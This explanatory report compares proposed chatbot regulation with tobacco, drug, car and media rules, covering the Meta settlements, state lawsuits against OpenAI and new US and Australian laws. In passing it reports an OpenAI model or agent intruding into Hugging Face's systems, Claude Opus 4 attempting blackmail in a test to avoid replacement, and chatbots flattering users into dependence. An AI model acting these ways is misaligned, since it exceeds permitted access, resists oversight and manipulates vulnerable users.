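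The federal government sued the tobacco companies separately in 1999, under a law written to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and secondhand smoke. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had barred this. She banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they delayed until 2017.

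### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

The lawyers who sued social media companies had studied the tobacco litigation. To get around Section 230, they challenged the design of the apps rather than the posts users see.

The first case to reach a jury involved a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, the negligence involved features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users.

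The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside and that Meta began its appeal in July. Google has also appealed. A Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". During the trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that testimony about design was straying into content, and an appeals court may consider the same objection.

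One day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general. A judge in Santa Fe later compared Meta to a polluting factory and ordered it to limit young people's time on its apps and pay another $567 million to repair the harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta said after the jury's decision that it would appeal.

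These two cases show why states have more bargaining power than individuals. K.G.M. had to persuade a jury that the apps had harmed her in particular. A state suing under its consumer protection law can collect a penalty for each violation, which adds up quickly with millions of users. If the law allows $5,000 per violation and a court counts each of 100,000 teenage users as one violation, the state can claim $500 million without first proving that any user was injured.

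A much larger case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023 (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were the first to go to trial. They accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks, and all 29 accused it of illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta calculated that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, close to the company's value. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely if not impossible, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, without admitting anything.

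### What Meta agreed to pay

News reports valued the settlement at $12.2 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The payment schedules attached to the agreement account for most of the difference, according to an analysis by PPC Land (2026).

| Payment | Guaranteed | If rivals also settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly instalments to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $11.66 billion | $16.68 billion |
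| Older privacy claims over data passed to third parties | $0.46 billion | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $17.21 billion |

Meta must pay at least $12.2 billion. The attorneys general announced a total of up to $17.1 billion, excluding legal costs. Meta's own figure of about $18 billion also includes Texas, which had its own lawsuit and, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains, settled separately for a little over $1 billion.

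Meta would pay the other $5 billion only if, within ten years, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopted equivalent limits on teenagers' use and those with annual profits above $10 billion made payments of their own. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join "right away".

The penalty is large for a technology company but small relative to Meta's revenue. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, compares it with the previous record of the past four years, the $1.4 billion that Meta paid Texas in 2024 over biometric data. Even the full $17.2 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) described the deal as a 1% tax that also puts pressure on Meta's rivals.

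### The two settlements side by side

The Wisconsin Department of Justice called the Meta deal the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco cases. Because of this ranking, an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) considered the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" true "in a descriptive way". The terms of the Meta and tobacco settlements are less alike.

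| | Tobacco, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The four largest cigarette makers | Meta, with more due if rivals settle |
| Amount | About $206 billion over 25 years, then yearly payments with no end date | $12.2 to $17.2 billion over ten years |
| What changes the amount | Inflation and cigarette sales | What rivals do |
| The product | Unchanged | Default limits on teenagers' use, for at least five years |
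| Marketing and public statements | No cartoons, billboards or marketing to the young | No false or misleading claims about safety features |
| Research and oversight | Industry research council closed, documents published, anti-smoking foundation funded | New research foundation with data from consenting users, independent auditor |

Meta agreed to change its product, which the cigarette makers never did. Its apps must cut teenagers off after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can loosen these limits. The apps will also hide the number of likes, interrupt long sessions and offer a feed that does not use Meta's recommendations. If all the named rivals adopt the same standard, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block starts at 10 pm.

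The two-hour limit does not count messages, or videos that run 22 minutes or longer. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't* argues that Meta probably got what it wanted, because it avoided a drastic redesign and pushed much of the work onto parents. New Mexico did not join the deal, and its attorney general complained that the deal leaves out protections the state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

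Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects to using settlements to regulate an industry. He told Bond (2026), in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, that legislatures and agencies normally write the rules and have to check that they respect constitutional rights. A settlement skips that check. Several state laws with similar limits are on hold because of First Amendment challenges, so the states might not have been able to impose by law what Meta agreed to. But Meta agreed only because a jury verdict might have cost it far more.

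The 1998 agreement shows how little a settlement can change if a company can recover the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) notes that the cigarette makers raised their prices to cover the payments and left their business much as it was, so a cigarette sold today is nearly identical to one from 1995. Within days of signing, the largest companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack. Americans were buying roughly 23 billion packs a year, so the increase was worth about $10 billion a year at existing sales, compared with an average yearly payment of about $8 billion.

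But the price rise also did much of the good. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking by about 4%, and by more among young people. The share of American high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although states were also raising cigarette taxes and the new foundation was running anti-smoking advertisements. The states spent most of their money on things other than reducing smoking, and because the payments shrink when sales fall, they gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

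Bloomberg Law notes that most social media platforms are free, so they have no price to raise. Fines and settlements would therefore not discourage teenagers from using them in the way that higher prices discouraged teenagers from smoking. The same is true of chatbots, since most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. If OpenAI raised its subscription price to pay a penalty, office workers and programmers would pay more, but a lonely teenager with a free account would not. To protect that teenager, a settlement would have to change the product.

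The Meta settlement does not cover chatbots, so a 15-year-old locked out of Instagram at midnight can still talk to one. Meta's stricter terms would take effect only after certain kinds of new competitor adopted the settlement's limits, and the agreement's list of those competitors excludes services whose main function is an AI chatbot.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In the months after Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, other states took steps towards suing it too. Several sent the company a subpoena, and OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In July an OpenAI model or agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter on 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion because it might have broken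 consumer protection and privacy laws.

On 28 September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Clay Calvert defends the media view of chatbots, but his *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) describes Florida's suit as a likely template for other plaintiffs.

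On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), and Arizona has a Democrat. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that this coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Texas sued separately the same month.

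The eight states share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as deception: OpenAI claimed that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states list several things that they say gave a false impression of safety:

- the company's former commitment to operating as a non-profit
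- a promise, which it did not keep, to devote more of its computing power to safety research
- the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that it claimed for its app
- safeguards that users can easily get around

The complaints also allege that chatbot replies encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, and that sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling are ways to make users dependent. They accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa separately challenges the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until the company can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

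### Why the states chose deception

Mississippi's claim for its medical costs would be hard to repeat against a chatbot company. The state relied on large, well-established relative risks. Nobody has measured how much chatbots raise the risk of suicide or psychosis, if they do, so a state cannot calculate what share of its psychiatric bills OpenAI should pay. Even if the 1.3 odds ratio for depression in the American survey were a true relative risk caused entirely by chatbot use, that use would account for less than a quarter of depression cases among daily users.

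A deception claim requires much less proof. A state generally has to show that the company made a statement likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. It does not usually have to show that any particular person was hurt, though a jury will probably find the case less persuasive if nobody was hurt.

This kind of claim also partly avoids the dispute over speech. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for a 13-year-old, a court can ask whether that was true without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech.

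The dispute comes up again when the states try to prove that the statement was false, because they will need transcripts of harmful conversations. It also comes up if they win and ask the judge to change how ChatGPT talks. An order to stop advertising the app as safe for children raises few constitutional problems, but an order to make the chatbot less agreeable raises several. The states' complaint about sycophancy is also about design, so it depends more on the arguments in the private lawsuits.

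Another difficulty is that courts often treat a vague boast, such as "the safest ladder you can buy", as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on, whereas a claim such as "holds 150 kilograms" can be tested. "Trustworthy and reliable", one of the descriptions the states object to, is closer to the boast, while an age rating is closer to the weight claim.

A company can also stop deceiving customers without making its product safer, by no longer claiming that it is safe. Judge Kessler banned the word "light", and the companies went on selling the same cigarettes in packets of different colours. The Meta settlement goes further because the states bargained over the design of the apps as well as Meta's statements.

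### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competing products lack. It cited parental controls, reminders to take a break and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards that it introduced in August. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Meta also called for industry-wide rules in August. The appeal is reasonable, since a teenager can easily switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, but a company facing ten state lawsuits also has an interest in sharing the burden.

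OpenAI has so far argued in court mainly about responsibility. In the suits over the shooting at Florida State University, it says that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Neither argument rebuts a charge of deception, because a company can mislead customers about a service as well as a product.

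OpenAI may have a better defence in what it has published, including its estimates of how many users are in crisis each week and its admission that its models sometimes answer them badly. It is hard to accuse a company of hiding information it has published. But these disclosures also show that OpenAI knew about the danger, which helps anyone who claims it failed to warn users properly.

### Do AI companies behave like tobacco companies?

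Kessler's ruling suggests a test for comparing the conduct of technology and tobacco companies. The tobacco companies knew that their product caused disease and addiction, but denied it for decades to protect their sales. A technology company that lobbies hard, releases products too early or profits from people who use them too much may deserve criticism, but its conduct matches that of the tobacco companies only if it told the public something its staff knew to be false.

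The case against Meta comes closest. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew from its own research that Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in Oakland that Meta's internal surveys recorded how often users met bullying, self-harm and violence. Meta published different figures, based on violations of its rules, and Béjar said these created "a false impression of safety". A day before the settlement, lawyers asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. Mosseri defended the company's record, and the case settled before the jury reached a verdict.

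The most damaging internal document about chatbots so far also came from Meta. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company's written rules for its AI characters allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules show that staff had accepted behaviour that most parents would find appalling, but not that Meta knew of injuries and denied them.

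OpenAI's critics can cite its own account of a decision to put users' approval ahead of testers' doubts. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that users complained, and it withdrew the update within days. It then explained that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the people who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI disclosed this within about a week, whereas Brown & Williamson kept its general counsel's memo on nicotine secret for three decades.

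Former employees have accused AI companies of keeping quiet about risks. In 2024 the news website Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the rule. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that AI companies hold important information about risks that they have little obligation to share. The tobacco industry's best-known whistleblower, Jeffrey Wigand, faced similar pressure when Brown & Williamson, where he had been research chief, sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement. However, the AI employees mostly warned about rushed testing and dangers from future systems, and none of them has produced a study of injured users that a company suppressed.

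Guest compares the two industries' influence over science and argues that technology companies create conflicts of interest, which often go unmentioned, by paying for researchers and institutes. Guest draws on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of large technology companies. They argued that both industries used this funding to look responsible, steer research questions and find sympathetic academics. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

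The tobacco companies' research council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on subjects that had little to do with whether smoking kills, and industry lawyers chose some of its projects. Taking a company's money is not evidence that research has been steered in this way. AI researchers often depend on companies for computing power and for data on how people use chatbots, and OpenAI helped to run the trial that linked longer use of ChatGPT with loneliness. Research funding would do more damage if it kept scientists from studying a question at all. No company has yet given outsiders the records they would need to find out whether its heaviest users have a higher suicide rate.

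Lobbying is the weakest part of the comparison because most large industries do it. AI companies and their investors lobby on a large scale. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic, however, backed a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

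The best evidence against the comparison is how much AI companies publish about their own products' failures, whereas no cigarette maker in the 1960s published annual reports on tumours in mice. The leading developers release a safety test report with most major models. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that in a test set at a fictional company, its Claude Opus 4 model had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Later that year it published an assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and let an outside group review it. The eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion.

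AI companies choose what to disclose, though, and they have been far more open about models attempting blackmail in tests set in fictional companies than about their chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers. A company can warn that AI may one day be catastrophic and still claim that today's chatbot is fine for children. The tobacco industry's 1954 "Frank Statement" also promised research and cooperation, so a company's promise to study a risk is worth little until outsiders can see the results. Lawsuits also discourage openness, because if every admission turns up in a complaint, a company's lawyers will advise it to write down and publish less, as tobacco lawyers did.

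In November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI companies had to talk openly about the dangers of their technology. Otherwise, he said, they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and neither disclosed nor prevented them. He was defending Anthropic's practice of publicising its models' worst behaviour. Critics see the practice as good marketing, and some officials in Washington accuse the company of using fear to get rules that suit it. The disclosures could be accurate even if both criticisms are right.

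Amodei's standard has two parts, talking about a danger and preventing it. AI companies do better than the tobacco companies on the first, at least for the dangers they have chosen to study. Their record on the second is mixed. OpenAI reports fewer bad replies after updates, but tests by Liao and colleagues found that some rival chatbots failed in most conversations. Nobody outside the companies knows what their staff have written to one another about users in crisis. In the tobacco cases, lawyers needed 40 years and a stolen box of papers to find out what company staff had written. Meta's internal documents came out at trials less than three years after the states sued, and Bond quotes a campaigner who expects legislators to draw on thousands of them. If the judges let the states' cases against OpenAI proceed, OpenAI will have to hand over documents too.

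## Which rules follow from treating chatbots like tobacco, medicines, cars or media?

If a state wins its case against OpenAI, a judge will have to decide what the company must do differently. Legislators are already deciding this, mostly by borrowing rules from products they know. Some of those rules have worked much better than others, and a rule that worked for one product will not always work for chatbots.

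### Tobacco: warnings, age limits, advertising and taxes

Congress wrote the warnings on American cigarette packets in 1984, in small text that smokers soon stopped noticing. Large warnings with pictures are more effective. In a randomised trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either picture or text warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

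ITIF opposes warning labels on chatbots because most people ignore them, as they ignore cookie banners. That is fair for small text, but the trial shows that a warning people notice can change what they do. Chatbot notices also serve a different purpose. New York's first chatbot law, passed in 2025, requires companion services to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Fraser and colleagues point out that people can have intense feelings for a chatbot while knowing that it is a program, so the reminder repeats what many users already know. They still support it because it has little downside and may help some people.

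The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company's speech as well as its power to forbid it. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement, the government may generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the burden is reasonable. Courts apply a stricter test to other compelled messages.

Courts have blocked even some cigarette warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first picture warnings, partly because the agency had estimated they would cut the smoking rate by only 0.088 percentage points. The FDA designed new ones, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that they were factual and uncontroversial. In January 2025 a Texas judge blocked them again, ruling that the agency had gone beyond the warnings Congress specified.

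Warnings about digital products have fared worse in court. Texas tried to make pornographic websites state that pornography is potentially addictive and harms brain development, but the Fifth Circuit blocked the requirement in 2024 because the claims were contested. Colorado required social media companies to show young users notices about how social media affects their health, but a federal judge blocked the law in November 2025, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. Minnesota, California and New York have also passed warning laws, and California's is due to take effect in January 2027.

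The wording of a chatbot warning would therefore matter a great deal. "You are talking to a computer program" is undisputed. "Chatbots cause depression" would probably fail, since the best American survey found only a modest association and could not separate cause from effect. A warning that chatbots sometimes give harmful replies to people in crisis would have a better chance, because OpenAI has published figures that support it.

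Age limits have a good record with cigarettes. In 2005 Needham, Massachusetts, raised its age of sale from 18 to 21. Between 2006 and 2010 the share of its high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%, while in 16 nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. Congress made 21 the national age of sale in 2019.

A shopkeeper can see that a grey-haired customer is an adult, but a website that wants to exclude children has to check everybody's age or guess it from their behaviour. OpenAI guesses from signals such as the times of day an account is active, and adults it mistakes for minors have to verify their age, for example with a selfie. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, but it relied on the states' long-standing power to keep such material from children, and most of what chatbots write is not pornography.

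Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries and found in 2000 that comprehensive bans on cigarette advertising cut tobacco consumption by about 6%, while partial bans had little effect because companies moved their spending to whatever was still allowed. The chatbot bills mostly concern advertisements inside the product itself. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban them all, and the CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would ban those aimed at particular users. The bills are meant to change companies' incentives, since a business funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. ITIF replies that advertising pays for free services and that poorer families would lose most without it. ITIF would instead require companies to label paid content.

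Taxes may be the most reliable tobacco rule and the hardest to apply to chatbots. When Congress raised the federal cigarette tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in 2009, the share of American teenagers who smoked fell by about a tenth almost immediately. Since most people use chatbots for free, a government would have to tax something other than the price, such as each hour a user spends beyond a daily limit. That would make very long sessions less profitable, but it would also tax long work sessions.

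### Medicines: approval first, recall afterwards

The case for approving drugs before sale rests largely on thalidomide, which the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve in 1960 without better evidence of safety. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where doctors had received samples. The case for monitoring drugs after approval rests on failures such as Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had by then caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease among Americans.

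Bernstein wants both tools for companion chatbots, and considers recall more urgent because so many of them are already in use. Several bills would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors. Bernstein thinks this works as a recall, which takes an unsafe product off the market until its maker has fixed it. Opponents call it a ban, which suggests that the state is prohibiting a technology, but the bills would leave customer service bots and travel planners alone, and a company could return to the teenage market with a chatbot that did not simulate a relationship.

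Drug approvals support the claim that such decisions need not be final. More than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. Of 21 new drugs that the FDA turned back in 2023, it had approved 11 by the end of 2024. Bernstein adds that companies start most recalls themselves, because they know the regulator could otherwise force one. No American agency has that power over companion chatbots. Without that power, a company that makes its chatbot less absorbing loses users to rivals that do not.

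Bernstein's health argument borrows the US Surgeon General's comparison that a lack of social connection does about as much harm as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. The same passage gives a 26% increase in the risk of premature death. That figure is hard to reconcile with the cigarette comparison, because persistent smokers in the British doctors study died at two to three times the rate of non-smokers. Both figures also describe isolated people, and researchers have not shown how many people chatbots isolate.

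A larger problem for the recall argument is that chatbots have unlimited uses, whereas the FDA approves a drug for a stated disease at a stated dose, so a trial can measure whether patients got better. Bernstein also wants companies to prove, among other things, that a chatbot does not displace human relationships, which could take years to test.

About one in five American prescriptions is for a purpose the FDA never approved, but a doctor decides whether each patient should get the drug. Teenagers can use a chatbot without anyone first deciding whether they should.

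One way to avoid the problem is to recall a feature and leave the rest of the chatbot on sale. That is easy for a feature such as stored memory, which a company can switch off. Companionship is harder to remove, because a user can type "pretend to be my girlfriend" into a general assistant. The company can train the model to refuse, but it will sometimes comply. A mechanic can replace a faulty brake, but a retrained chatbot might still play the girlfriend in one conversation in 50, and no proposal states what rate would count as repaired.

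Bernstein's reframing also omits a step, because a recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective. The bills would remove a whole class of products without examining any of them. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz often pressured departing users to stay, while Flourish, a wellness companion, never did. A recall could treat the two differently, but a ban on simulated companionship might remove both from teenagers' phones. The bills would be closer to recalls if they let a company present evidence that its companion was safe and had an agency judge it.

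Restricting companion chatbots is also difficult because some people already depend on them. Users of Replika and ChatGPT reported distress when the companies abruptly changed how their chatbots behaved. Bernstein sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached, while Fraser and colleagues see it as a reason to give notice and phase in restrictions. The two positions are compatible, and phasing in restrictions resembles how doctors taper patients off some drugs.

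### Cars: standards, crash reports and remote repairs

Cars may be the best example of regulation making a popular product safer without taking it off the market. Charles Kahane of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that safety technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Deaths per mile driven fell by more than three quarters over the same period, though better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving also helped.

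Car safety rules mostly set a result and let engineers decide how to reach it. In a crash test, for example, the forces on the dummy's head and chest have to stay below set limits. Regulators could set a similar standard for chatbots by running conversations like those of Liao and colleagues and setting a maximum rate of harmful replies. This suits chatbots better than a list of forbidden phrases. ITIF argues that the tobacco comparison fails because every cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals while chatbots differ. That is a sound objection to banning all chatbots, but the wide differences between them are also the main reason a performance standard might work, because they suggest that the worst products could meet a standard that the best already meet.

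Manufacturers can learn to pass a test without making a safer product. Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, until American regulators exposed it in 2015. A chatbot regulator would need to keep some test conversations secret and change them often. It would also have to show that test scores predicted injuries, as researchers have done for crash ratings.

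Car regulation also depends on counting crashes. The US government has recorded every fatal crash on public roads since 1975, and since 2021 the makers of cars with automated driving have had to report their crashes to NHTSA. Nobody keeps a comparable record for chatbots. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires companion services to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users were harmed. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners should record whether a chatbot was involved in a suicide. Bernstein would make companies report harmful effects and hours of use, and asks whether schools that use AI tutors should report too. Cost is a weak objection because companies already collect much of this information for advertising and training. However, regular reports drawn from intimate conversations would need strict privacy rules.

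Car regulators have also dealt with a product that its maker can change remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them an update meant to make drivers using its Autopilot system pay more attention. Four months later, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Bernstein proposes remote recalls for chatbots, and the Tesla case shows why someone outside the company has to check the repair. No one outside OpenAI has checked its estimate of how much its update reduced bad replies.

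Cars have one purpose, though, and engineers can agree on what counts as a bad outcome. Rules about brakes also don't raise free-speech objections. A limit on a chatbot's harmful replies to suicidal users would be fairly easy to defend, but a regulator that extended it to bad advice about politics, religion or marriage would soon be deciding which opinions a chatbot may express.

### Media: ratings, parental controls and voluntary codes

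American films and video games carry ratings that their industries assign, mainly to avoid government censorship. Shops and cinemas enforce the ratings though no law requires it, and their enforcement has improved. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent unaccompanied children to buy video games rated for people over 17, and 85% of them succeeded, compared with only 13% in 2013.

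Parental controls have a weaker record. From 2000, American television sets had to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating. In a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, only 16% of parents said they had used it.

ITIF would rely on this model but improve the controls. It proposes a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a phone or computer, which would signal to every app that the user is a minor, so adults would never have to prove their age. It also wants parents, not the state, to set time limits and decide how flattering a chatbot may be, because what is "addictive" for one child may be valuable for another. The flag is a good idea because it takes parents so little effort. But it protects only the children whose parents set it, and Sewell Setzer's mother did not know what he was using until it was too late.

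ITIF's defence of flattery is less convincing. It cites the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer agreeable chatbots, but those experiments also found that agreement skewed how users judged their own conflicts. User preference is also a weak argument against regulation, since few people consider smokers' preference for nicotine a reason not to regulate nicotine.

FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* makes the constitutional case against restricting chatbots. Its strongest example is a New York bill, S 5668, that would fine companies when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply leads to demonstrable harm. The bill would give officials power over much ordinary conversation. FIRE also expects age checks and time limits to fail in court, as similar rules for social media did in several states. But in 2025 federal appeals courts let social media age laws in Mississippi and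 Florida take effect while the lawsuits continued.

Film and game ratings work because reviewers can examine the product before it goes on sale. The games industry's ratings board has long warned that its ratings do not cover what players say to one another online. Conversation with a chatbot is similarly unscripted and makes up almost the entire product, so a rating could describe what the maker intends but not what a particular child will read.

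Voluntary codes also depend on the industry's good faith. Cigarette makers adopted an advertising code in 1964 that forbade appeals to the young, but in the late 1980s R.J. Reynolds began using a cartoon camel to advertise its best-known brand. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's internal rules on users' emotional reliance the most advanced anywhere, better than the laws they studied, but outsiders can't enforce the rules or see how consistently OpenAI applies them. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are helping states draft chatbot rules while trying to exempt some of their key products.

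### What the new laws borrow

Legislators have mixed the models, and the mixture has changed quickly.

| Law | Main duties | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Refer suicidal users to help; remind users that they are talking to a program | Tobacco warnings |
| California, 2025 (SB 243) | Similar duties, plus break reminders for minors, yearly reports and a right for injured users to sue | Tobacco warnings, with some crash reporting |
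| Australia, 2025 | Assess the risk of harmful content; check ages where the risk is high; report to the regulator each year | Media classification, backed by fines |
| California, September 2026 | Limit minors' time; assess risks to children; alert parents to threats of self-harm; submit to an audit | Cars |
| New York, October 2026 | Remove 12 kinds of feature for minors; check ages | Recall of features |

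Small differences in wording determine which products these laws cover. New York's 2025 law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for tasks such as research, so it may not cover ChatGPT. California's law exempts only systems "used only for" such purposes, and ChatGPT clearly has other uses.

OpenAI supported California's new law, SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine. The law combines time limits with safety plans, and companies could be liable if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Its requirement to alert parents could save lives, but some teenagers' problems are at home, and they may stop confiding in anyone if they know a parent will be told.

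New York's second law, S9051B, goes furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which works from the bill's text, lists the 12 banned categories. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship, flatter, offer personal opinions, encourage secrecy or produce sexual material. The ban also covers any user whose age the company has not checked. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* notes that at least one way of checking must not require government identification. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An earlier version would have let injured users sue.

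The evidence behind the 12 categories is uneven. Experiments support the concern about flattery, and the audit of companion apps supports a rule against emotional appeals when a user tries to leave. The case for restricting memory is weaker, and that rule could backfire. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Read literally, this would stop it from recognising that a boy who says he is "fine now" told it yesterday that he wanted to die.

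Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, considers vagueness a general problem. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may respond by making its chatbot curt with children or by barring them from using it.

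Australia regulates chatbots by content, through an industry code that covers any online service that might produce or provide harmful material, including pornography sites. Industry wrote the code, but the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, had to approve it and can seek penalties of nearly A$50 million. Services with a high risk of producing restricted material must check ages, while those with a medium risk may reduce the risk instead. The code also covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which lets the regulator reach small developers through a few large companies.

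Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code with the two 2025 American laws and OpenAI's own rules. They sorted the measures into "locks and blocks" (age checks and content filters), measures against unhealthy relationships, and accountability. They judged Australia strongest on locks and blocks and on accountability, and OpenAI strongest on relationships, but none of the four combined all three. One of the three researchers has a disclosed honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner.

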